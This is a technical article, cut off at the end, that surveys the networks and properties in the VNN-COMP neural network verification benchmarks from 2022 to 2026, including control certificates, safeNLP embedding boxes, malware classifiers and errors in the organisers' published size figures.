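CIFAR-100 has photographs the same size as CIFAR-10's but 100 classes instead of ten. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, so a network for it takes 12,288 inputs. The α,β-CROWN team trained four residual networks for CIFAR-100 and one for TinyImageNet, with between 5.4 and 31.6 million parameters. The network with the most parameters has 68,836 ReLUs, while one with half as many parameters has 286,820. Since a verifier splits cases on ReLUs, a parameter count can be a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

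The CIFAR-100 networks classify only 52% to 55% of test images correctly, and the TinyImageNet network only 35%. The team used only images that the network classified correctly, 98 in all, so a high score on this benchmark is possible even when the network misclassifies most test images.

VGGNet16, a well-known classifier for the large ImageNet photograph collection, is much bigger, with 138 million parameters and 13.6 million neurons. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Bak wanted tools to analyse larger networks. The properties let only some of the inputs change, from a single pixel to slightly more than 95,000 inputs. The report explains that changing every input caused a problem in the public software for reading property files.

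The significance of a claim that a tool "verified VGGNet16" depends on the property's *effective input dimension*, the number of inputs it lets vary. When this is 1, the permitted images lie along a line segment, and the network's output along that segment is a function of one variable, however many neurons the network has. The same network is far harder to verify with 95,000 free inputs. After the 2022 edition, Brix and colleagues still listed networks of this size as an open challenge when most of the input can change, mainly because of the memory they require.

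#### Different questions about CIFAR-10

The VeriNet team designed its bias-field benchmark to have a low effective input dimension. A bias field is a smooth change in brightness across a picture, like the effect of uneven lighting. Müller and colleagues describe how the team put an extra layer in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The layer takes 16 numbers as input and applies the corresponding brightness change to one fixed photograph, so each photograph needs its own network, with about 45,000 neurons. The property is arguably more realistic than the usual $\ell_\infty$ ball, which lets each pixel vary independently, because lighting changes neighbouring pixels together.

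The MN-BaB team's two networks, SRI ResNet A and B, have the same architecture, but B was trained against a stronger attack than A. The pair was meant to show how training affects verification, and the shared architecture makes the comparison cleaner than the ERAN team's pairing from the previous year. However, the permitted change varies from image to image and depends on how well an attack works against the network being verified, so A and B are not tested on identical properties.

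#### Cars and aircraft parts

Changan Automobile objected that most benchmarks were about image classification, while self-driving also requires segmentation, which means identifying the pixels that belong to an object. The company supplied two simplified versions of a U-Net, a common segmentation network, trained on photographs of cars. The input is 31 by 47 pixels, with three colour channels and a fourth channel that holds a stored mask. The network labels each pixel and outputs the number of labels that match the mask. The property is that this number stays above 1,314 of 1,457 when each colour value changes by up to 1/255 or 3/255.

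Because the property allows roughly 10% of pixels to be wrong, a car's outline can shift a little without breaking it, whereas a digit's label can't change at all. A proof therefore doesn't guarantee that any particular pixel is correct, and the wrong pixels could all lie in the same part of the car.

Collins Aerospace's networks estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component from sensor readings taken over a stretch of time, so that an airline can replace the part when it needs replacing and not on a fixed schedule. The company asked for three kinds of property:

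- *Robustness*: the estimate stays within bounds when between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- *Monotonicity*: when readings shift in a given direction by 5% to 20%, the estimate moves in the direction it should.
- *If-then*: when the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply to regions around individual data points. The if-then properties cover whole regions chosen in advance, as the ACAS Xu properties do. Of the properties in the 2022 list, the if-then properties are the closest to requirements an engineer might write before training a network.

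#### Small networks for control and mathematics

Veena Krish's benchmark uses controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Two of the tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, are standard exercises. In the third, an aircraft joins another in flight. Each network has at most 512 neurons. Tools must determine whether limited sensor noise in one particular situation could make the network issue a different command. This is local robustness applied to a decision instead of a label. Each proof covers a single decision, so it doesn't establish that the spacecraft lands. Krish took the networks from research on verifying behavior over many steps, which requires a tool to solve the one-step problem repeatedly.

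Bak's second benchmark concerns networks that predict how probability spreads through a moving system. For a robot that might start anywhere in a box, the network estimates how likely it is to be in each place later. Each property for the robot has a random distance from an obstacle and a random probability threshold, and the tool looks for a state within that distance whose probability is above the threshold. The other two systems are an oscillator and a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Müller and colleagues list these networks as having 128 to 512 neurons and 4 to 8 inputs in one place, and 64 to 192 neurons and 3 to 14 inputs in another. The first figures match their entry for Krish's controllers, so someone may have copied them across by mistake.

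A two-level lattice network, the subject of Ferlez's benchmark, computes a maximum of minimums. Given linear functions $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$ and several chosen sets of them $s_1, \ldots, s_m$, its output is

$$f(x) = \max_{j}\ \min_{i \in s_j}\ \ell_i(x).$$

For example, $|x|$ equals $\max(x, -x)$, with one linear function in each set. Ferlez used between 8 and 64 linear functions, with as many sets as functions, and two inputs that each range from −2 to 2. This regular structure lets his tool FastBATLLNN decide such a property in time polynomial in the number of neurons, as long as the number of inputs is fixed. General-purpose tools receive the same network as an ordinary stack of layers, in which most weights are zero, and cannot use that shortcut.

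The property compares the output with a random number. About half the time, the number falls inside the range of outputs that the network can produce, so a counterexample exists whichever way the inequality points. When the number falls outside the range, whether a counterexample exists depends on the direction of the inequality, which is also random. Roughly three quarters of the instances should therefore be SAT, an unusually high share. FastBATLLNN's results are in line with this estimate, as 21 of the 32 instances it solved were SAT.

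#### ACAS Xu and the count for 2022

ACAS Xu was labeled "unscored" in 2022 but not in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), so it probably missed only one year of scoring.

Published counts of the benchmarks scored in 2022 disagree. Müller and colleagues report 12, but α,β-CROWN won with 1,274.9 points, and a tool can get at most 1,200 points from 12 benchmarks, or 100 from each. The ranking must have counted 13 by treating SRI ResNet A and B as separate benchmarks, each with 72 instances and its own six-hour time budget. α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB and VeriNet, the only tools to take part in all 13, took the top three places.

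For 2022, Brix and colleagues count 12 scored benchmarks and one unscored, but the yearly report lists two as unscored, ACAS Xu and cifar2020. Their breakdown by network type adds up to only 11 benchmarks. They mention three convolutional benchmarks, all based on CIFAR-10. The yearly report has four scored convolutional benchmarks, including VGGNet16, and only Oval21 and Cifar Bias Field use CIFAR-10. Most likely, they counted cifar2020 as the third and left out VGGNet16 and the Collins Aerospace networks. However, the maximum parameter count they report, 138,356,520, can only be that of VGGNet16.

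## Which networks and properties were added from 2023 to 2025?

The scored list grew from 10 benchmarks in 2023 to 20 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, with none removed. Eighteen of the 25 had not been in the competition before 2023, and about half of those 18 process images. The additions that differed most from earlier years were a few very small control networks, for which a proof helps show how a machine behaves over time, not just a single decision.

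### The lists year by year

There was one scored list in 2023. From 2024 on, each benchmark counted toward either the regular or the extended track.

| Benchmark | Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | Scored | Regular | Regular |
| TLLVerifyBench | Two-level lattice networks | Scored | Regular | Regular |
| NN4Sys | Databases, later also video streaming | Scored | Regular | Regular |
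| Collins RUL CNN | Remaining life of aircraft components | Scored | Regular | Regular |
| VGGNet16 | ImageNet photographs | Scored | Extended | Extended |
| cGAN | Generated pictures of a vehicle ahead | Scored | Regular | Regular |
| Distribution shift | Slanted handwritten digits | Scored | Regular | Regular |
| Traffic signs | Road signs, binarised networks | Scored | Extended | Extended |
| ml4acopf | Power grids | Scored | Extended | Extended |
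| ViT | Small vision transformers | Scored | Extended | Extended |
| MetaRoom | Indoor objects, moving camera | Unscored | Regular | Regular |
| Yolo | Object detection | Unscored | Extended | Extended |
| CCTSDB | No description | Unscored | Extended | Extended |
| Collins Aerospace | No description | Probably unscored | Extended | Extended |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | – | Regular | Regular |
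| TinyImageNet | Photographs in 200 classes | – | Regular | Regular |
| LinearizeNN | Aircraft taxiing controller | – | Regular | Regular |
| safeNLP | Sentences sent to a chatbot | – | Regular | Regular |
| CORA | Digits and small photographs | – | Regular | Regular |
| LSNC (LSNC-ReLU in 2025) | Stability of a drone controller | – | Extended | Extended |
| cersyve | Safety certificates for controllers | – | – | Regular |
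| MalBeWare | Malware classification | – | – | Regular |
| SAT ReLU | Logic puzzles with known answers | – | – | Regular |
| SoundnessBench | Hidden counterexamples | – | – | Regular |
| Relusplitter | Older instances made harder | – | – | Extended |

The biggest turnover came in 2023. Only four of the 12 benchmarks scored in 2022 were scored again: NN4Sys, VGGNet16, TLLVerifyBench and the Collins Aerospace maintenance networks. ACAS Xu returned, and five new benchmarks were added. The eight that were dropped included the plain MNIST networks and every CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifier. Tools could still attempt the older sets, and *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* gives results for 13 sets from 2022, but these did not count toward the scores. VGGNet16 had a wider range of properties than before. The 2022 set allowed at most about 95,000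 inputs to change, while the 2023 description allows all 150,528.

The number of scored benchmarks doubled from ten to 20 in 2024, but only LinearizeNN, safeNLP, CORA and LSNC were entirely new. All ten scored benchmarks from 2023 stayed, and that year's four unscored ones joined them. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet returned from 2022 in reduced form, with two networks and one network respectively. NN4Sys grew from six networks to 12 when its proposers added networks that choose the video quality for streaming.

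The 2023 results also support the guess that teams voted largely for benchmarks their tools could run. Of the fourteen benchmarks that carried over into 2024, all five with results from six or seven tools in 2023 went into the regular track, and all five with results from three tools or fewer went into the extended track. The other four had results from four or five tools each, and two went into each track.

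In 2025 the regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had nine. Three of the five new benchmarks (SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench and Relusplitter) were designed only to test verifiers. According to the counts by track in Ladner and colleagues' report, seven of the nine extended benchmarks moved to the regular track in 2026, leaving only CCTSDB and Collins Aerospace in the extended track. An overview in the same report still shows the 2025 tracks, probably because nobody updated it.

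### Pictures: slant, camera movement and road signs

#### Distribution shift

Like the bias-field benchmark of 2022, the Marabou team's distribution-shift benchmark, new in 2023, models a realistic change to a picture. Here the digits slant, a distortion called shear. The team joined two networks into one. The first is a generative model $g$, which takes a digit image $x$ and a short list of numbers $z$ describing the shear, and draws the slanted digit. The second is an MNIST classifier $C$. For a fixed image of the digit $t$, the tool must prove

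$$\arg\max_i C(g(x,z))_i = t \quad \text{for all } z \text{ with } \|z - \mu\| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average shear for that image, which another network computes in advance. The competition lists 792 inputs for this benchmark, made up of 784 pixels and eight other numbers. Since the image is fixed, probably only those eight numbers vary.

A proof covers only the slanted handwriting that the generative model $g$ can draw, so the guarantee doesn't extend to any kinds it draws badly. In 2023, the benchmark's first year, α,β-CROWN settled all 72 instances, proving 67 and finding counterexamples for five. Marabou, the proposers' own tool, settled 60.

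#### MetaRoom

MetaRoom comes from indoor robotics. Its networks sort objects into 20 classes from a colour image of 32 by 56 pixels. The tool must prove that the classification does not change when the camera moves slightly, either by shifting along one axis or rotating about another. The proposers built a dense three-dimensional map of points for each scene to compute what the camera would record from a slightly different position. They give movements of 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples.

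In the research behind MetaRoom, the only variable is how far the camera moves. For the competition, the proposers instead recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and let all 5,376 values vary independently between those limits. The resulting set of images includes every one the moving camera could take, so a property proved for the whole set also holds for the camera. The set also includes many images that no camera movement could produce, so a counterexample (a SAT answer) doesn't establish that the robot would ever make the mistake. In 2023, when MetaRoom was unscored, α,β-CROWN proved 94 instances and found counterexamples for five.

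#### Traffic signs

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained three networks to classify German road signs into 43 classes. The networks are *binarised*, meaning that many of their weights and neuron outputs can only be −1 or +1. This makes them small, and they need little computation, which matters in a car. The networks for 64×64, 48×48 and 30×30 pixel images correctly classify 96.45%, 95.28% and 81.54% of the German test signs, respectively. The 30×30 network has no real-valued parameters.

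Binarisation makes it harder for a verifier both to bound a network's outputs and to find counterexamples. A neuron that outputs the sign of a sum jumps from −1 to +1 at zero. If the sum could be either negative or positive, the tightest bounds on the output are −1 and +1, however narrow the sum's range. A standard PGD attack also works poorly, because the output is flat on both sides of the jump and gives the attack no direction to follow.

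The properties specify ordinary local robustness. For each network, the proposers drew three test images and used five distances (1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably out of 255 grey levels). This gave 45 instances of 480 seconds each, or six hours in total. In 2023 no tool proved any of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 42, Marabou for 19 and PyRAT for eight, while NeuralSAT gave 35 wrong answers and lost 5,250 points.

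These 45 instances are less varied than they seem, because a counterexample within distance 1 is also within distances 3, 5, 10 and 15. At most three instances were unsettled, so at least six of the nine images must have a counterexample within distance 1. The benchmark showed that the networks were very fragile. No tool proved any instance robust, so the tools with the best attacks earned the points.

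#### CORA

The CORA team went back to simple networks and varied the training instead. Its benchmark has one architecture, seven layers of 250 ReLUs, and three datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For each dataset the team trained the network in three ways:

- *Standard training* uses the images as they are.
- *Interval bound propagation* computes crude bounds on the outputs during training and rewards the network when the bounds are good.
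- *Set-based training*, the team's own method, passes a whole set of perturbed images through the network at once.

The second and third methods aim to make a network both more robust and easier to verify. Verifying a single instance can take days, but the limit here is about 30 seconds, based on the 180 instances and 1.5 hours in total listed in the 2026 counts by Ladner and colleagues. The counts also list only 60 distinct properties, so each property applies to three networks. If those three networks were trained on the same dataset, one by each method, as seems likely from the counts, the benchmark makes a cleaner comparison than the SRI ResNet pair of 2022, where the permitted change depended on the network.

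The choice of dataset alone nearly doubles the network's size. The MNIST version has about 575,000 parameters, and the other two have about 1.1 million. Each input needs 250 weights, and a colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, while a digit has 784.

### Control: proofs about what happens next

The properties above all require the right answer near one data point. The two new control benchmarks, LSNC and cersyve, use networks hundreds of times smaller, but a complete set of proofs would show something about how a machine behaves for as long as it runs.

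Both consider a machine with a state $x$, such as a drone's position, tilt and speeds. A neural network controller takes the state as input and outputs a command. The machine then moves to a new state $x'$, which depends on the old state and the command. This cycle repeats indefinitely, so directly checking the controller's behaviour over time would mean following infinitely many steps from infinitely many starting states.

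#### Lyapunov stability

A *Lyapunov function* avoids following the steps. It is a function $V$ that gives each state a number, rather like its height above the bottom of a bowl. It must be zero at the target state (for a drone, hovering in place), positive everywhere else, and lower after every step:

$$V(x') < V(x) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ in the region other than the target.}$$

This condition covers only one step, but if it holds throughout the set of states where $V(x) < c$, a machine that starts in that set can never leave it, because leaving would require $V$ to rise. Since $V$ keeps falling, the machine also approaches the target, given some mild continuity conditions.

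Suppose the state is one number, the target is 0, and each step squares the state, so $x' = x^2$. If $V(x) = x^2$, then $V(x') = x^4$, which is smaller than $V(x)$ exactly when $x$ is between −1 and 1 and is not 0. Starting from 0.5, $V$ falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 and then to about 0.004. Starting from 2, it rises from 4 to 16 and then to 256. The system is stable only for starting points with $V < 1$. A tool should answer UNSAT for the states with $V$ between 0.1 and 0.9, because $V$ falls from all of them, and SAT for those with $V$ between 0.9 and 1.1, because $V$ does not fall from some of them.

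The α,β-CROWN team introduced its benchmark, LSNC, in 2024 with two models of a drone that moves in a vertical plane. In one, the controller receives the drone's full state. In the other, it receives only part of the state, and a second small network estimates the rest. The team put the controller, the Lyapunov function and the drone's equations of motion, which contain sines and cosines, into a single network file. Brix and colleagues list these models at 210 and 406 parameters.

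For 2025 the team replaced the equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, and renamed the benchmark LSNC-ReLU. The whole model has 275 parameters and six inputs, making it the smallest in the 2025 list apart from some of the SAT ReLU logic puzzles. The change let tools that handle only ReLUs attempt the benchmark, but a proof now applies to an approximation of the drone's motion. How well the proof carries over depends on the accuracy of that approximation, which the tool doesn't check.

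The shape of the instances also changed. In 2024, each model had 20 instances, each a random box within the region of interest. Since 2025, each instance has been a random ring of states with $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. In both versions, solving one instance proves only part of what stability requires, because the condition must hold everywhere in the set. The competition scores each instance separately and does not check whether the instances together cover the set.

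#### Safety certificates

Researchers at Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon universities proposed the cersyve benchmark for 2025. It covers safety certificates for nine common control tasks. These certificates are about never doing something forbidden, whereas stability is about reaching a target.

A car approaching a wall must not let its distance $d$ from the wall fall below zero. At one metre from the wall and 20 metres per second, it has not yet broken this rule, but no controller can prevent a crash, because the car needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Checking that the present state obeys the rule is therefore not enough. A certificate is a function $B$ that also excludes states from which a crash is unavoidable. Here $B = v^2/(2a) - d$ would work, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the braking rate, because $B$ is at most zero exactly when the car can still stop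 in time.

The tool must prove two things about a certificate, written here with $B(x) \le 0$ for "certified":

1. **Constraint satisfaction:** every certified state obeys the rule.
2. **Forward invariance:** if a state is certified, the next state is certified too.

A machine that starts in a certified state is then in a certified state after every step, and it always obeys the rule. In cersyve, $B$ is a neural network, and the proposers merged it with the controller, the motion and the rule into one file. The state consists of two to six numbers, and the networks have roughly 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

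These properties must hold for every state in a bounded box that contains the machine's entire state space. The proposers note that even the ACAS Xu properties cover only part of their state space.

| Property | Inputs covered | What the tool proves | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | Surroundings of one data point | The answer stays the same | Nothing about other data points |
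| Lyapunov stability | A region around the target | $V$ falls at the next step | The machine approaches the target, once proofs cover the whole region |
| Safety certificate | The whole bounded state space | Certified states are safe and lead to certified states | A machine that starts certified never breaks the rule |

An image that fools a classifier exposes a fault in the classifier, but a state where $V$ rises, or a certified state that leads to an uncertified one, shows only that this particular $V$ or $B$ doesn't work. The drone may still be stable, and another function might prove it. During training, a developer can use such a counterexample to adjust the function and try again. The cersyve benchmark includes two networks for each task, one from before this fine-tuning and one from after, presumably so that it has some false properties as well as true ones.

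Ladner and colleagues count 12 networks, with one instance each and about 90 seconds per instance, but nine tasks with two networks each would make 18. Either the scored set leaves out some tasks or the count is wrong.

### Sentences and malware

#### safeNLP

Verifiers work on lists of numbers that can vary smoothly, and sentences do not vary smoothly. Marco Casadio and colleagues dealt with this in safeNLP, new in 2024, by verifying a small classifier that sits behind a language model. They used two datasets. One contains questions about whether a chatbot is a machine, which EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully, and the other contains medical queries. They built each property in steps:

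1. Take a sentence from the class that matters, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Make variants with the same meaning by changing characters, changing words, and having the language model Vicuna rephrase the sentence.
3. Turn every variant into a vector of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a model that gives sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. Such a vector is called an *embedding*.
4. Draw the smallest box that contains all the vectors.

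The tool must prove that the classifier puts every point in the box into the right class. The two classifiers, one per dataset, each have a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters. Casadio and colleagues trained them against attacks inside the same boxes. The benchmark has 1,080 boxes at 20 seconds each, for a total of six hours. In 2026 these boxes made up nearly a third of all instances in the regular track.

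A proof here applies to a box of vectors, not to sentences themselves. If each sentence were represented by two numbers instead of 30, three variants at (1, 2), (1.5, 4) and (3, 3) would give a box from 1 to 3 in the first number and from 2 to 4 in the second. The box contains the corner (3, 2), which might not correspond to any sentence. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, so a set of variants can occupy very little of it. A new rephrasing can also land just outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The verified network doesn't include Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier and determines where each sentence lands. The proposers suggest using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems, but the guarantee would still cover only regions of vectors.

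#### MalBeWare

MalBeWare joined the regular track in 2025 without a published description. The overview table from Kaulen and colleagues lists it as malware classification, with about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. In the 2026 counts, it has three networks and 50 properties. Each property is applied to all three networks, which makes 150 instances of about 100 seconds each.

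MalBeWare probably originated in a study from Vanderbilt University. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) verified classifiers that identify malware from pictures made by drawing each byte of a program file as a grey pixel. Programs from the same family tend to produce similar textures, so an image classifier can tell the families apart. The team used Malimg, a set of 9,339 such pictures from 25 malware families, at 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 inputs. Their simplest classifier connects these inputs directly to 25 outputs and has 102,425 parameters. The input and parameter counts match MalBeWare's entry, so the benchmark probably uses the same data, and its smallest network may be that classifier.

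If so, one of the three networks is linear, and a verifier can check any of its local robustness properties exactly with simple arithmetic, because no neuron needs splitting.

Robinette and colleagues checked local robustness and questioned what it means for malware. A photograph still shows the same thing after its pixels are slightly altered, but a program may no longer run after its bytes are. They argued that researchers should choose changes that make sense for the kind of data, and they showed how much this matters on a second dataset, BODMAS, which describes each program by 2,381 features. Some are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a debug section is present, and others range into the billions. Using the same $\epsilon$ for all of them would be meaningless, so the team varied different types of feature separately. MalBeWare's input size indicates that it uses the pictures, where a single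 $\epsilon$ is at least possible.

### Two benchmarks known mainly by their numbers

In 2024, Brix and colleagues listed four benchmarks whose proposers had not yet sent descriptions. By 2025, MetaRoom and Yolo had descriptions, but CCTSDB and the Collins Aerospace benchmark still had none, although both had been scored for two years.

CCTSDB was called "cctsdb-yolo" in 2023, after a Chinese traffic-sign dataset and a family of object detectors. Its networks have about 100,000 parameters, but only two inputs vary. These probably control something simple, such as the position of a mark on a photograph, because two numbers can't describe arbitrary changes to an image. α,β-CROWN was the only tool with a result in 2023. It settled 39 instances, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. The benchmark also has 39 instances in total in 2026.

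The Collins Aerospace benchmark has one network with 1.8 million parameters and about 1.2 million inputs, eight times as many inputs as VGGNet16. This is consistent with a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels, which has 1,228,800 values. The benchmark is probably the one that appeared in 2023 as "collins-yolo-robustness", since both have six instances. Six is very few, and the 2026 budget allows an hour for each. In 2023, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT both found counterexamples for all six. If this is the same benchmark, the properties for the competition's largest inputs were all false, so no tool had to prove any of them.

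## Did the benchmarks move from MNIST and ACAS Xu to larger networks?

The benchmarks moved to larger networks until 2022. In their summary of the first three editions, Brix and colleagues report that the largest network grew from under a million parameters to 138 million. No benchmark since has used a larger one. ACAS Xu is still in the main ranking, and none of the nine benchmarks introduced in 2024 and 2025 has a network above two million parameters.

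In the 2024 report, Brix and colleagues still describe "a significant increase in the diversity, complexity, and scale" of the benchmarks, and Kaulen and colleagues repeat the sentence word for word in the 2025 report. The table below shows that diversity did increase.

| Edition | Scored benchmarks | Largest network (parameters) | Layer types and functions added | Applications added | Average benchmarks per tool |
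|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 (no ranking) | 855,600 (probably too low) | Fully connected, convolutional; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Image recognition, control | 3.0 of 5 |
| 2021 | 8 | 42 million, sparse | Residual, pooling | Database indexing | 5.5 of 9 |
| 2022 | 12 | 138 million | Batch normalisation, softmax | Image segmentation, component life, query sizes | 7.3 of 13 |
| 2023 | 10 | 138 million | Transformer, sign, trigonometric, squaring | Image generation, power grids | 7.0 of 10 |
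| 2024 | 20 | 138 million | Leaky ReLU, clipping | Sentences, object detection, stability | 9.3 of 12 |
| 2025 | 25 | 138 million | None | Malware, safety certificates, tests of verifiers | 13.7 of 16 |

The averages for 2020 to 2022 come from Brix and colleagues. The totals beside them are the most benchmarks that any one tool attempted. The later averages are calculated from the tools' own lists in 2023 and from the organisers' tallies for the regular track in 2024 and 2025. The average tool attempted 60% of the benchmarks in 2020 and 86% in 2025, but the 2025 figure covers only the regular track, whose benchmarks the participants chose themselves. If the extended benchmarks that teams listed for 2025 are included, the average is roughly 17 of 25, or 69%, about the same share as in 2023.

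The competition also stopped introducing new layer types. All five benchmarks added in 2025 use only fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs, which the competition already had in 2021.

### The maximum stopped growing in 2022

A single benchmark set the record for network size in each year, nn4sys in 2021 and VGGNet16 in 2022. The largest nn4sys network was a database index, and most of its 42 million weights were zero. The 2020 maximum is less certain, because two of the CIFAR-10 networks used that year must have had more than two million parameters each. If so, the maximum grew less than 70-fold in two years, rather than about 160-fold. Depth also grew, from 8 layers to 18 and then 27, but later reports omit it.

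VGGNet16 has been the largest network in every list since, but the maximum size in the main ranking fell in 2024, when VGGNet16 moved to the extended track. For two years, the largest network in the regular track was a 68-million-parameter image generator from the cGAN benchmark.

Ladner and colleagues place VGGNet16 in the regular track again for 2026. They give no parameter counts for the five benchmarks that were new that year, so some could include a network larger than VGGNet16, though this is unlikely in most of them. Judging by their names, two reuse ACAS Xu. Another is about adaptive cruise control, and a fourth uses image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The fifth, "smart_turn_multimodal", has no description.

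### The typical network is much smaller

A maximum describes only one of the 25 benchmarks, so the median size of each benchmark's largest network is a better measure of the typical case. The sizes in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* give a median of about 1.3 million parameters for that year. The median was 1.1 million in 2024 and about 1.0 million in 2025. These figures leave out Yolo, whose published size is wrong. The network that Brix and colleagues give as the largest of 2020 would be close to the middle of the 2025 list.

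The 2025 benchmarks can also be grouped by the year in which they, or an earlier version of them, entered the competition:

| First year | Benchmarks still scored in 2025 | Largest network among them | Median of the benchmarks' largest networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 2021 | 1 | 37 million | 37 million |
| 2022 | 5 | 138 million | 3.8 million |
| 2023 | 9 | 68 million | 1.3 million |
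| 2024 | 4 | 1.1 million | 100,000 |
| 2025 | 5 | 1.7 million | 625,000 |

The table somewhat exaggerates the decline because it includes only benchmarks that stayed in the competition. The 2022 edition also had several small networks, such as controllers with at most 512 neurons, that dropped out a year later. Still, the competition has not added a network of more than ten million parameters since 2023, with the possible exception of Yolo.

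Three benchmarks in the 2025 list contain only networks smaller than those of ACAS Xu, which have about 13,000 parameters. They are LSNC-ReLU (275 parameters), cersyve (1,000 to 4,000) and safeNLP (4,000), and all three first appeared in 2024 or 2025. The vision transformers are larger, but still have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

Small networks account for even more of the instances. In the 2026 regular track, ACAS Xu, LSNC-ReLU, cersyve and safeNLP together have 1,358 of the 3,373 instances, or 40%. Each benchmark has equal weight in the scoring, so these four don't account for 40% of the points.

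### ACAS Xu and MNIST never really left

Twenty of the 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 were carried over from 2024, one of them in reworked form. The 12 from the 2024 regular track made up three quarters of the 2025 regular track. All 25 returned in 2026, a few of them in new versions.

ACAS Xu was in the regular track in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and other benchmarks also use its networks. Relusplitter, which makes old instances harder, uses ACAS Xu as one of its sources. ACAS Xu appears in four of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 edition: the original, Relusplitter and two new ones named after ACAS Xu.

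MNIST is a more complicated case. The plain MNIST benchmark lost its scored place after 2022, so the common account is right about that. But handwritten digits survive inside three of the 2025 benchmarks:

- The distribution-shift benchmark ends in an MNIST classifier.
- CORA trained three of its nine networks on MNIST.
- Relusplitter uses the old MNIST benchmark as another of its sources.

After three years, CORA returned the original task, local robustness of a fully connected ReLU network, to the main ranking. Its MNIST networks have about 575,000 parameters, slightly more than the largest network in the old MNIST benchmark, which has six layers of 256 neurons and works out at about 532,000.

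CIFAR-10 has also remained in use. Its plain convolutional classifiers disappeared from the scored list in 2023, but the vision transformers, three CORA networks and part of Relusplitter still use the dataset.

### Errors in the published figures

Anyone repeating these comparisons should know that several of the organisers' figures are wrong or change meaning between years.

- **Yolo.** Kaulen and colleagues list it at 22,000 to 37 million parameters and 1 to 308 inputs. Except for the lower parameter count, these are the figures for NN4Sys. They can't be right for Yolo, which has one network and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels in three colours, or 8,112 numbers. The same row appears in the 2024 and 2026 reports.
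- **Residual networks.** Müller and colleagues give 10.1 and 15.2 million parameters for the two CIFAR-100 networks that were later reused, and 14.4 million for the TinyImageNet network. The 2024 and 2025 tables give 2.5, 3.8 and 3.6 million. The older figures are four times as large in each case, which suggests that they are file sizes in megabytes, at four bytes per parameter. The range of 5.4 to 31.6 million for the full 2022 set would then really be about 1.4 to 7.9 million.
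- **Input dimensions.** The column for effective input dimension does not always count only the inputs that vary. For the Collins Aerospace maintenance networks it gives 2 to 200 in 2022 and 400 to 800 from 2023, although the description of the properties stayed the same. The later figures are probably the total number of inputs.
- **Tracks in 2026.** The regular track had 24 benchmarks, not the 16 that the overview by Ladner and colleagues still labels "regular". The scores confirm this, since α,β-CROWN earned 2,344 points there and 16 benchmarks could have given it at most 1,600.

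The unit of size also changed, from neurons in the 2022 overview to parameters in the overviews since 2023. The choice of unit can change which network is larger. The larger of the two reused CIFAR-100 networks has 286,820 ReLUs and 3.8 million parameters, while the largest two-level lattice network has about 16,000 neurons and 67 million parameters. The CIFAR-100 network is about 18 times larger when measured in neurons but about 18 times smaller when measured in parameters.

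### Why parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty

Even if the figures are correct, a larger network is not necessarily harder to verify. Difficulty depends more on how many ReLUs can change state within the permitted inputs and how tightly a tool can bound the rest.

#### Stable and unstable neurons

A ReLU is *stable* for a property if it is active for every permitted input or inactive for every one. A stable ReLU behaves as a linear function, so a tool never has to split on it. Only *unstable* ReLUs, which are active for some permitted inputs and inactive for others, can require a split into two cases. With $u$ unstable ReLUs there are at most $2^u$ cases, however many neurons the network has.

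For a neuron in the first layer, stability is easy to work out. Let $z$ be its weighted sum before the ReLU, $w_i$ the weight of input $i$, and $S$ the set of inputs that the property lets vary. If each of these inputs can change by up to $\epsilon$, the change in $z$ is at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|.$$

Suppose $z$ is 0.5 for the original MNIST image, and the absolute values of the neuron's 784 weights add up to 12. The old MNIST benchmark used distances of 0.03 and 0.05. At 0.03, $z$ can move by 0.36, so it stays between 0.14 and 0.86 and the neuron is stable. At 0.05, $z$ can move by 0.6 and reach −0.1, so the neuron is unstable. The second instance has the same network and image as the first, but one more neuron for the tool to split on.

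Relusplitter shows the reverse, that a network can become harder without computing anything new. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University built it to turn stable neurons into unstable ones while keeping the network's function the same. A simple identity shows how this is possible. For any number $\tau$,

$$z = \tau + \max(0,\, z-\tau) - \max(0,\, \tau-z).$$

If $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, its ReLU is stable. With $\tau = 2$, the right-hand side computes the same value with two ReLUs, and both are unstable because $z$ can be on either side of 2. This adds only a few parameters to the network, but a tool that doesn't account for the connection between the two ReLUs has up to four cases to consider instead of one.

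#### Effective input dimension

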